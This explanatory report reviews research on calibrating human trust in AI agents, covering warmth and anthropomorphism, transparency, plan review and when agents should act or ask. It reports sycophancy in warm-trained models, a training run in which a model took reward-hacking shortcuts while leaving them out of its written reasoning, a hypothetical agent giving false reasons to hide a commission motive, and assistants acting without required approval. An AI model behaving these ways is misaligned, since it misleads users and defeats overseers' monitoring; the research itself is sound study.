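A larger experiment, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), found no such gain in trust. In it, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food. One group used a warm, empathetic version. Another used a version with humanlike features, including a name, casual language and a varying response speed. A third group's version had both the warmth and the humanlike features, and a fourth group's had neither.

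With both changes, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real rewards, they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, and the average amount was practically the same for the most and least humanlike versions. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of even a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect.

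This average may combine different effects in different countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the warm manner. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers looked at many outcomes, so these differences need further testing before they can be treated as findings about Brazil or Japan.

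The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Kadambi and colleagues had each person try nine chatbots in turn, some of them deliberately cold, which made differences in manner easy to notice. Their participants also judged a source of information, whereas the game tested whether people would hand something over to the AI. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues propose that humanlike design raises trust only if people also see the AI as competent and as sharing their goals. Competence ratings did not change in their experiment but rose with warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, so the proposal fits both. It doesn't settle what happens after months of use, because five minutes of talking about food is too little time to get very close to a chatbot.

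### What warmth training does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmth may make a model less reliable, which would make extra trust in a warm agent more harmful. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions, so in this report's terms they were training models to appear benevolent.

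The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies more warmly without changing their content. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and fits the harder conditions better. In one of these conditions, the user stated a false belief along with the question. For example, if a user says they feel low and think the Earth is flat, a warm model may offer sympathy and agree. Researchers call such agreement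 sycophancy. Warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

The user's sadness had the largest effect of any personal detail. On questions where the user stated no false belief, it widened the gap in error rates between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Telling the model that the user felt close to it made no reliable difference, so the extra errors came from the model's warmth and the user's distress rather than from the user's stated affection.

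Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included cold versions of only two models. The main error figures barely changed in the final version, but its title is more cautious, with "makes" changed to "can reduce".

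Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, responded to the preprint by arguing that the training itself, rather than warmth, caused the damage. They called for comparing warm models with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. When they did this with three small models and nearly ten times as many conversations, the original-tone models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, and often more. The small Llama model scored 74% on questions about common misconceptions before training and 65% after either kind of training.

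The objection is strong for small models but weaker for large ones, since cold training on the same conversations did the large models little harm. Cold answers are also more direct, however, which may itself help accuracy. The reply also contains some evidence against warmth. Shi and colleagues tested whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, and compared uniformly warm training with training that fitted the tone to the subject. The uniformly warm version was less honest in all six comparisons, across three models and two sets of training data. With 125 questions in the test, some of the gaps could be due to chance, but it would be odd for chance to produce all six in the same direction. Their sycophancy test provides little evidence about warmth, because the models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before training and could hardly get worse.

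Instructing a model to be warm can change its accuracy even without training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss. But the same blanket instruction raised the small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped it reason. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy but doesn't always, and the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the method. All the models in this dispute are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

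### When trust rises and reliability falls

If warmth raises trust and lowers reliability, the two effects multiply. User B from the earlier example accepts 4 of an agent's 20 wrong answers, or 20%. Suppose warmth training makes 7 more answers wrong, close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found. If B checks as carefully as before, B now accepts about 5 wrong answers. Suppose B also relaxes because the agent is pleasant, and accepts 40% of wrong answers. B would then accept 8 errors from the original agent and about 11 from the warm one, nearly three times the initial 4. The 40% is made up for illustration, since nobody has measured how much warmth weakens checking.

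The real result could be worse, because sycophantic errors are especially hard to catch. They repeat what the person already believes, so they lack the conflict with existing beliefs that often helps people spot a wrong answer. The method in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* would miss these errors, because it sets aside cases where the AI agrees with the person's first decision.

None of these studies shows the same people both trusting a model more and getting worse answers from it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without measuring anyone's trust, and Kirk and colleagues measured reliance without checking the answers people received. Kirk and colleagues did run standard tests on their model, however, and steering it from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6%. That range is 1.5 times as wide as the one used in the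 trials, but the rise was steady, so the versions that people relied on more were probably also more sycophantic. Most of the model's other test scores stayed within 2% to 5% of normal across the range used in the trials. Steering therefore seems to have made the model more agreeable without making it much less capable, and a user who never stated a false belief might have lost very little.

The models in these studies only talked with users, so the studies don't show whether closeness also leads people to let an agent act without asking. The theory of relationship equity predicts that it would, since partners with plenty of goodwill stop relying on explicit agreements. In the email agent's case, the user would drop the preview because the agent is charming, and the agent would be more inclined to approve of whatever the user was about to tell the supplier.

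### Whether these bonds are attachment

Kirk and colleagues count separation distress, perceived understanding, reliance and self-disclosure as markers of attachment. Psychologists often use the word more strictly. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay near an attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied this definition to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that bonds with AI can matter a great deal to people, but conclude that the studies do not establish either attachment in this sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

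By this standard, the trials by Kirk and colleagues give only partial evidence of attachment. They measured sadness at separation directly, with a single question. Wanting to discuss problems with the AI is close to seeking comfort, but none of the published measures corresponds to a secure base. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and they call this a sign of dependency. Addiction in the reviewers' sense requires more, such as losing control of the habit or continuing despite real harm.

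The review also has weaknesses. The original search records were lost, so the team reconstructed its set of studies and does not claim that the set is complete. The finding that 12 studies fall short of proving attachment also does not rule out that attachment is common, particularly if few of them tested for all four functions.

Other researchers think the concept fits. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents research that uses attachment science to explain how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. In a study described in Boles (2026), *Chatbot attachment issues*, some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. Stronger bonds also seem to go with more dependence. In a survey of 123 Replika users, cited in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, those who rated the relationship more highly reported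 more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But the respondents came from social media groups for companion chatbots, so the sample may overrepresent devoted users.

Without valid scales, it is hard to know whether a study has measured attachment, dependency, liking or trust, Andree Hartanto of Singapore Management University told Research@SMU (2026). Hartanto's group has developed an AI Attachment Scale with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States.

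How people use an agent matters more for calibrating their trust than whether their bond with it is real. Someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort will often be sad when they ask it something, and in tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models the most. Shi and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in small models, where emotional messages improved honesty but usually made medical reasoning worse.

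A close bond can also lead users to lose trust for reasons unrelated to reliability. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes an interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and technical faults broke users' trust and led them to give up the relationship. These users were reacting to a companion that no longer seemed like itself. If a developer retrained a warm model to stop agreeing with false beliefs, the users closest to it might trust it less even though it had become more reliable.

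## What transparency does for calibration

Users often have to guess why an agent does what it does, however they see it and however long they have used it. A designer can reduce this guesswork by having the agent reveal its goals, plans, reasons, uncertainty and limits. People often trust an agent more when it does this. Improving calibration is harder, because the information also has to lower trust when the agent is about to make a mistake.

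### What an agent can disclose

In 2013, the human factors researcher Joseph Lyons identified six things a robot can make clear to a person, which he called models. Four describe the robot and its work, and two describe how it understands the person and the division of labour between them. The table applies them to an agent that a user has asked to book a trip to a Lisbon conference for under £600.

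| Lyons's model | What the trip agent might say |
|---|---|
| Intentional (its purpose) | I find and book travel. The company that makes me earns a commission on some hotels. |
| Task (its goal, plan and limits) | I have picked a flight and am comparing hotels. I can't book trains. |
| Analytical (how it decides) | I drop anything over budget, then rank the rest by travel time. |
| Environment (conditions around it) | Hotel prices are rising, and one airline's website isn't loading. |
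| Teamwork (who does what) | I will choose the flight and hotel. You approve each payment. |
| Human state (how it reads the user) | You seem short of time today, so I will ask one question instead of five. |

Disclosing the commission gives the user a reason to check the agent's choice of hotel more carefully than its choice of flight. The statement about payments makes the limit of the agent's authority explicit. In the email case, the alarmed user could have objected in time if the agent had announced that it would send the reply without a preview. A full account of how it chose its wording would not have helped. Telling users how the agent reads their mood lets them correct a wrong guess, though some may dislike learning that it guesses at all.

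Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published another model in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It starts from the idea that people keep track of a situation by noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. An agent can support each of these with a separate level of information.

| Level | What the trip agent might say |
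|---|---|
| 1. What it is doing and plans to do | I am about to book the 10:15 flight for £180, then a hotel near the venue. |
| 2. Why | A £120 flight was available, but it lands after the opening session starts. |
| 3. What it expects, and how sure it is | You should arrive two hours early. There is about a one in ten chance that a delay makes you miss the opening, and the fare is non-refundable. |

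The third level is the most likely to give the user a reason for doubt, because the first two provide only the plan and a sensible argument for it. But the estimate at the third level has to be informative. If an agent gives the same "one in ten" estimate for every flight, the user can't use it to decide which flights to worry about.

The three levels describe a decision well but give little information about who gets to make it. For example, "I am about to book" doesn't tell the user whether the agent is waiting for approval. Lyons's teamwork model covers this, and Chen and colleagues added two-way communication and the partners' roles to a 2018 version of their model.

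### Raising trust and calibrating it

An explanation may help a user recognise good work or just make the agent sound competent. The made-up scores below show why an experiment has to vary the agent's reliability to tell these effects apart.

| Average trust (0 to 100) | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 50 |
| Explanations that only persuade | 75 | 65 |
| Explanations that improve calibration | 75 | 35 |

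A researcher who tested only the reliable agent would see trust rise from 60 to 75 with either kind of explanation. Testing both agents would show that the persuasive explanations leave a 10-point gap in trust between them, while the useful ones widen it to 40. Even then, the averages would not show whether people can tell one agent's good decisions from its bad ones, as user B can and user C can't. To find that out, the researcher needs to record which of a single agent's right and wrong decisions people accept.

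Bobko, Hirshfield and colleagues (2023), in *Human-agent teaming and trust calibration*, varied transparency and reliability together. In the task, which Lu describes in *Crime-mapping collaboration*, a person and an agent, each with data on different crimes, worked under time pressure to decide on a shared map where to send limited crime-prevention resources. People rated their trust in the agent and could change its allocations, which the researchers used to measure reliance. The researchers expected transparency to make no difference when the agent was reliable and to improve calibration when it was not.

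Bobko and colleagues conclude that transparency led to calibrated trust. People also trusted the reliable agent more, and those with the transparent agent felt better about the task and found it less demanding. The result is encouraging, and the design suits the question. But the task may have favoured transparency, because the agent had data that its partner could not see, so disclosure gave people something to judge its choices by. By contrast, someone reading an agent's plan for an everyday errand already has most of the facts and has to find the mistake without help.

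### Reviewing a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people calibrate their trust in an agent. Its 248 participants used a language-model agent for six simulated errands. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Half the participants could edit the plan before it ran, and half could approve or correct each action during the run. The study combined these two conditions to make four groups. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the result.

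Three of the six plans were correct, and the others had flaws that were easy to miss. For instance, the plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. Trust in the flawed plans was calculated from the published scores.

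| Errand | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. Like user C, they showed almost no sign of telling correct plans from flawed ones. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored 50% or 51% by that measure, and anyone who trusted all six original plans would have scored 50%.

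The last column shows a weakness in the measure. Most people who trusted the credit card plan got a correct payment, yet their trust counts as a mistake. The plan for Japan was correct, so trusting it counts as correct, but the errand nearly always failed, usually because the agent went on to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users couldn't have found that error by reading the plan, because the agent hadn't made it yet.

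People judged results somewhat better than plans. In the group that could change nothing, 66% of judgments about the results were right, while trusting every result would have been right 54% of the time. But at least 57% of this group trusted a wrong itinerary for Japan.

Letting people edit the plans did not improve calibration. It helped a little with the currency exchange, where the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that needed no changes. The alarm errand succeeded for 89% to 95% of those who had to accept the plan and 75% to 82% of those who could edit it. Checking each action worked better for the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. Taking part in either stage was more demanding and made people less confident about that stage, but it did not significantly affect their overall trust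 in the agent.

People with a more trusting disposition were slightly worse at judging the results (r = −0.17). This weak correlation counts against Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

Everyone in this experiment saw the plan, so it doesn't show whether seeing a plan is better than not seeing one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and the participants were doing invented errands for small bonuses. Developers seem to examine plans for their own projects more closely, since they reject a larger share of Claude Code's plans than of its single requests. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remained might be harder to find in a well-written plan.

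### Robots that explain a surprise

An explanation may matter more when an agent has just done something unexpected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, put 82 people in a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot that had to lead them to a supply drop by the fastest safe route. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, and the researchers told participants to follow this route strictly. On the real mission, the robot left that route before the river came into view.

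The robot did this silently for half the participants. For the rest, it gave spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. The robot then crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early for a random half of each group. For the other half, it hit quicksand and missed the drop.

Right after the turn, people rated the explaining robot 1.2 points more trustworthy than the silent one on a seven-point scale. The gap was still 1.0 just before they learned the outcome and 0.8 afterwards. Talking alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the updates hadn't raised trust during training. The explanation mostly preserved trust that the silent robot lost.

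Kox and colleagues see this as protection against undertrust when a robot has good reasons for a change of plan, which is a benefit if the change was a good one. But the robot used the same words before successful and failed outcomes, so the explanation couldn't help anyone tell in advance which was coming. In the failed missions the explanation also turned out to be wrong, since the river had not fully dried up. The explaining robot still kept its advantage, and there was no sign that the effect of the explanation depended on the outcome.

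Some of that remaining trust may be reasonable. A robot that explains itself has at least shown that it had a reason, and one bad outcome is weak evidence of how often it chooses well. But the experiment tested only one level of reliability, so it shows that an explanation can raise trust, not whether it improves calibration.

The robot's explanation made people think better of its ability and integrity but had no significant effect on their view of its benevolence. The robot gave the explanation after making its decision and did not ask for approval, even though it was leaving a route that people had learned to treat as fixed. It had permission to choose the fastest safe way, which may be why an explanation was enough. Kroon's rescue robot had no such permission, and its promise to do better did not restore trust.

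*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot that reminded a fictional user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembered the time as 5 pm. When the user questioned this, one version of the robot repeated the information, while the other explained itself and presented its records. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place and what most likely explained the discrepancy.

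| | Robot without explanation | Robot with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed the user's memory or another user error | 50% | 22% |
| Blamed the robot | 20% | 19% |
| Thought someone else had changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| Would take the medication at the robot's time | 69% | 59% |

The explanation had a large effect on whom people suspected, but neither it nor making the robot friendlier had a statistically significant effect on when they would take the medication. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot.

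Transparency may still affect behaviour. People followed the robot's time in 87% of cases when they blamed the user and in 34% when they thought someone had altered the information, so shifting suspicion from the user to other people should reduce how often they follow the robot. The observed drop of 10 percentage points is in the expected direction, and with 88 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

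Wang and colleagues call the general pattern a tendency to overtrust. But the video never shows which time was right, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. Their best evidence for overtrust is that 46% of those who thought the robot itself was at fault would still have followed it. Even these people may have assumed that an hour's difference was harmless, and none had a memory of their own to defend.

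### What different partners need to know

How much an agent should disclose depends partly on how closely it works with the user. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a Delft University of Technology dissertation, distinguishes transparency, where an agent discloses information, from explainability, where it also clarifies that information. "I am going to the kitchen" is transparent, and adding "because it is the closest room we haven't searched" makes it an explanation.

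Seventy-two people each carried out two simulated rescue missions with one of four versions of RescueBot. In one mission, the person and the robot had four victims each to rescue and could work almost alone. In the other, they had to bring eight victims to the same place in a fixed order, and RescueBot could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. Verhagen paused the missions to ask participants what the robot was doing, what it had found and, in the fixed-order mission, what it could not do.

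| Questions about the robot answered correctly | Partners work mostly alone | Partners depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| Silent except for requests for help | 18% | 56% |
| States what it is doing | 42% | 59% |
| Also explains why, every time | 47% | 71% |
| Explains mostly once, and says less when time is short | 44% | 69% |

When the person and the robot worked mostly alone, hearing what the robot was doing more than doubled people's scores, and hearing its reasons added little. When they depended on each other, a robot that said what it was doing without giving reasons was hardly better than a silent one. Only the version that explained every time did significantly better than the silent one. But the version that cut back its explanations scored just two points lower than the one that always explained, so the data give little reason to prefer constant explanation.

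People may have scored higher in the linked mission because they attended more closely to a partner they needed. The questions also differed between the missions, which may have raised the scores too. In the linked mission, two of the eight questions were about things the robot could not do, and even the silent version revealed these when it requested help.

People trusted all three communicative versions more than the silent one, but explanations did not detectably raise trust beyond plain statements. Participants whose robot gave reasons did rely on it more than those with the silent robot, leaving it to rescue more of the victims they had found. RescueBot was slow and limited but did not misreport what it found, so relying on it was fairly safe. The study therefore shows how communication affects trust in an honest partner, but it did not test whether people would notice a bad one.

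Team performance was also associated with knowledge of the robot, but not significantly with trust in it. Scoring 10 percentage points higher on the questions was associated with team performance about 1 point better when the partners worked alone and 2.7 points better when they depended on each other. These results are correlational, but they suggest that designers should ask what users know about an agent as well as how they feel about it.

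The other parts of the relation also change what a user needs to hear. Permission is one of them, because the consequences of a decision matter most to the person who has to make it. In Verhagen's work on morally sensitive decisions, people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a choice. A user who must approve a non-refundable fare needs the third level of information more than one who only wants to know when the flight leaves. Someone who has booked fifty trips with the agent can probably skip the explanation of how it ranks flights, but should hear if an update has changed it.

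An agent that users feel close to may need to disclose limits that a colder agent would not. In trials by Kirk and colleagues, people were more likely to believe that a model without memory remembered them if it behaved warmly. A friendly travel-booking agent that keeps no memory between sessions would need to say so, or its user may assume that it remembers their allergy when it books a hotel with meals.

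### Detail that persuades or goes unread

More disclosure is not always better. In a study by He and colleagues, one participant complained that the agent's plans were "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way". Another found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". A long plan can therefore contain every fact a user needs to find an error, but the user may not read it closely enough to find it. Kox and colleagues similarly point out that delegating to a robot saves no effort if the person has to follow everything it does.

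One answer is to shorten explanations, as RescueBot did, since people knew almost as much about the robot when it stopped repeating itself. An agent could also change what it discloses as the user's trust changes. If its disclosures are fixed, it can at least start with whatever might change the user's decision. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would say that the fare is non-refundable before explaining how it ranked the options.

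Detail that people do read can mislead them. He and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which convincing explanations led people checking facts with a language model to rely on it too much when it was wrong. They also cite work by Chromik and colleagues on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which an explanation leaves people thinking they understand a system better than they do. The neat numbered plans in He and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect. One participant praised the format for leaving "less room for errors", although the numbering did not show whether the steps were right.

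An agent's reason for a choice is most useful when the user can check it. For example, the user can check the one-line explanation "The cheaper flight lands after the opening session" against the airline's timetable. "This flight best matches your needs" sounds just as helpful, but it includes no facts the user can check.

### When the stated reasons are false

Checking is harder when the explanation concerns the agent's own motives. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the behaviour. Suppose the trip agent chooses a hotel because of the commission but tells the user it did so for the location. The hotel may really be close to the venue, but the user now has a false belief about why the agent chose it.

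Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a more direct view of why they act. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that shows how this view can become misleading. Training rewards a model for good results, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. In this run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, even if it kept taking them.

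Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also states that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The model's behaviour was probably getting worse, but anyone who judged it by the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving.

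Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% increase in signs reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, it would later take 126 in the same number of tasks, about 46 of them silently. The silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The drop in shortcut-related language therefore greatly exaggerates the improvement, though someone reading the reasoning could still catch most shortcuts.

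Google did not use this small training run for any production model, so the numbers do not show how often a released agent conceals its reasons. They are fairly good evidence of what caused the concealment, though, because in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

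Models also differ in how far they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet. A model with this control could more easily keep a motive out of its reasoning, though having the ability is not evidence of deception.

An agent's account of what it did is easier to verify than its account of why. The user in Lisbon can compare the booking with the airline's receipt and the budget. To find out whether the commission affects the agent's choice of hotel, someone would have to give it the same request many times with the commission switched on and off. A single user can't do that, but the company or an independent tester can.

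## How agents can adapt to the user, and the risks

No fixed setting suits both a user who is irritated when an email agent asks before every step and a user who is alarmed when it never asks. Designers can instead let the agent adapt to its user by changing its manner, how much initiative it takes and what it discloses.

Each kind of adaptation requires different knowledge. To adapt its manner, an agent needs to know how the user likes to be spoken to and how they feel at the moment. To adapt its initiative, it needs to know which actions the user would approve and how disruptive an interruption would be. To adapt its disclosures, it needs to know what the user already understands. If the aim is to calibrate the user's trust, the agent also needs to know how that trust compares with its own reliability, so it must judge both accurately. Mistakes about initiative are usually the most serious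 because they can lead to actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email the user didn't approve, rather than just a tactless remark.

Much of what an agent knows about its user is guesswork. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent keep facts it has observed, such as an explicit delegation, separate from states it has inferred, such as the user's attention or confidence. An agent might send a routine reply because the user told it to or because she seems relaxed about such replies, but she has given permission only in the first case.

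### When to act and when to ask

In 1999, Eric Horvitz set out principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. As Oh and colleagues summarise them, such software should weigh the benefits of acting on its own against the costs and its uncertainty. A simple rule for acting or asking follows from this idea. Let *p* be the chance that the user would approve of an action, *c* the cost of overstepping if they would not, and *a* the cost of interrupting them to ask. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Asking costs *a* whatever the answer is. The benefit of a wanted action cancels out, because the user gets it either way. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *a*, which means when

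*p* > 1 − *a*/*c*.

Suppose asking the user carries a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty for overstepping is 0.5, as it might be when an agent files a message in the wrong folder, the agent should act without asking once *p* exceeds 0.80. If the penalty is 5, as it might be when the agent writes to a supplier, *p* has to exceed 0.98.

The agent can estimate *p* from the user's past answers. One standard method divides the number of approvals plus one by the number of requests plus two, which gives 0.5 when there is no record. Four approvals in a row are enough to pass the lower threshold (5/6, or 0.83), but the higher one takes 49. The table applies this method to a made-up history with the email agent.

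| Action | Approvals | Estimated *p* | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a message | 4 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | Act |
| Send a routine reply | 60 of 60 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Act, narrowly |
| Send a price quote | None yet | 0.50 | 0.98 | Ask |

The approvals for routine replies raise *p* only for routine replies. An agent that counted all three actions as "email" would have 64 approvals out of 64 and would send its first price quote without asking. *Multi-device trust transfer* similarly distinguishes a person's general trust in a system, whatever the task, from their contextual trust in it for a particular task. Even "sending or publishing" may be too broad, since many people in Yan's experiment approved the airport call but not the public post.

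Even 60 approvals can mislead the agent, because they show that the user liked the replies after previewing them. Most of the students who felt delegation regret had no complaint about the email itself. So *p* has to be the chance that the user would approve of the agent acting *unasked*, and a record of answered requests is weak evidence of that. The agent could find out with one more question, such as whether it may send routine replies without a preview from now on. If the user has told it always to ask, the record doesn't matter.

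The rule also depends on users reading what they approve. Suppose they catch only 13.6% of the actions they would object to, which was the refusal rate for the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Asking then prevents little harm, so the rule favors acting without asking when *p* exceeds 1 − *a*/(0.136*c*). For the supplier email, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.85. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a bad basis for design because the agent would act without asking more often when its user checked less carefully. It would be better to ask less often about small things, so that users pay attention to the questions that matter.

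The agent can also burden the user less by asking at a better moment. In a survey by Oh and colleagues, people accepted correct but unrequested help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted it 97.8% of the time when the agent did the work overnight, even though the result needed corrections in the morning. Some of this difference arose because the immediate help used computing capacity that the person's own work needed. But when there was no such conflict and the help took only ten minutes to review, people still preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of cases. An agent can therefore prepare a reply now and show it later, which burdens the user less than an interruption and leaves the decision with them.

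### A week with a proactive assistant

The same 30 people also read four logs, each showing what an assistant did over a simulated week. The participants were students and professionals who regularly used language models, and 26 had used agents. The logs covered study sessions, groceries, deliveries and a workshop, and the assistant's work was correct in all of them. The logs differed only in whether the assistant kept to the level of intervention the user had asked for.

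In one log, a person taking a language class tells the assistant, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2, the assistant proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On day 4, it adds another session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it has done. The slot is free and the details are right. In other logs, the assistant makes the opposite mistake and keeps asking for confirmation after the user has told it to go ahead.

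Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. Trust stayed high when the assistant followed the preference all week and declined when the assistant repeatedly ignored it. The table shows the average change from one rating to the next.

| Assistant's behaviour at the two ratings | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Kept to the preference both times | +0.17 |
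| Kept to it, then departed from it | −1.86 |
| Departed from it, then kept to it | +1.27 |
| Departed from it both times | −0.44 |

When the assistant respected the preference on day 2, ignored it on day 4 and respected it again on day 7, trust began at 4.43, dropped, and recovered only to 3.43. Although participants rated the final action highly appropriate, at 4.71, one explained that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

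Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. Part of the imbalance may come from the scale, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Someone at 4.43 who loses 1.86 points has fallen 54% of the way to the bottom. If they then regain 1.27 points, they have risen 52% of the way to the top. Under the simple updating rule, the two rates are about equal and very high. Well-calibrated trust would also recover only partly here, because an assistant that has broken an explicit instruction once in three tries is less trustworthy than one that never has, even if its latest action was fine.

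People minded unwanted action much more than unwanted questions. When the user required approval, participants in 68.3% of comparisons preferred an assistant that asked first but did incomplete work to one that did perfect work without asking. When the user had fully delegated the task, only 15.0% chose an assistant that did incomplete work without asking, and the rest chose one that asked needlessly but did perfect work. In the act-or-ask rule, this corresponds to a *c* well above *a*. Needless questions can still damage trust, and one participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

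These participants read about someone else's week, and the questionnaire had them judge each time whether the assistant had been right to ask or go ahead, which drew their attention to permission. People busy with their own work might not notice or care about a single unapproved calendar entry. The logs also tested whether assistants obey a preference the user has stated twice, which is easier than inferring one.

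Current agents do not do even this reliably. Oh and colleagues ran nine language models through simulated weeks with users with different preferences. The best, Claude Opus 5, matched the preferred level of intervention 52.4% of the time, and the others matched it between 39% and 51% of the time. The main tests were run with extended reasoning off, but turning it up improved one model's work without much improving its match with users' preferences. Agents did better with users who liked to review things than with those who liked to delegate. Many of their errors were therefore probably unwanted questions.

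### A robot that plans around trust

An agent can go further by estimating and influencing the user's trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that does this while it clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scores nothing if the person steps in. Otherwise, it scores as follows.

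| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |

The robot can observe the table but not the person's trust, so it plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for situations that are partly hidden. This requires two models of the person, the first of which predicts how trust changes. After each outcome, new trust equals *α* × old trust + *β*, plus some random variation, with a different *α* and *β* for each object and result. The simple updating rule used earlier has the same form, with *α* equal to 1 minus the rate. To fit the model, Chen and colleagues had 222 people watch videos of the robot and rate their trust from 1 to 7 after every object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, more steeply when it had been high. Trust changed little when the person stepped in, presumably because they had learned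 nothing about what the robot could do.

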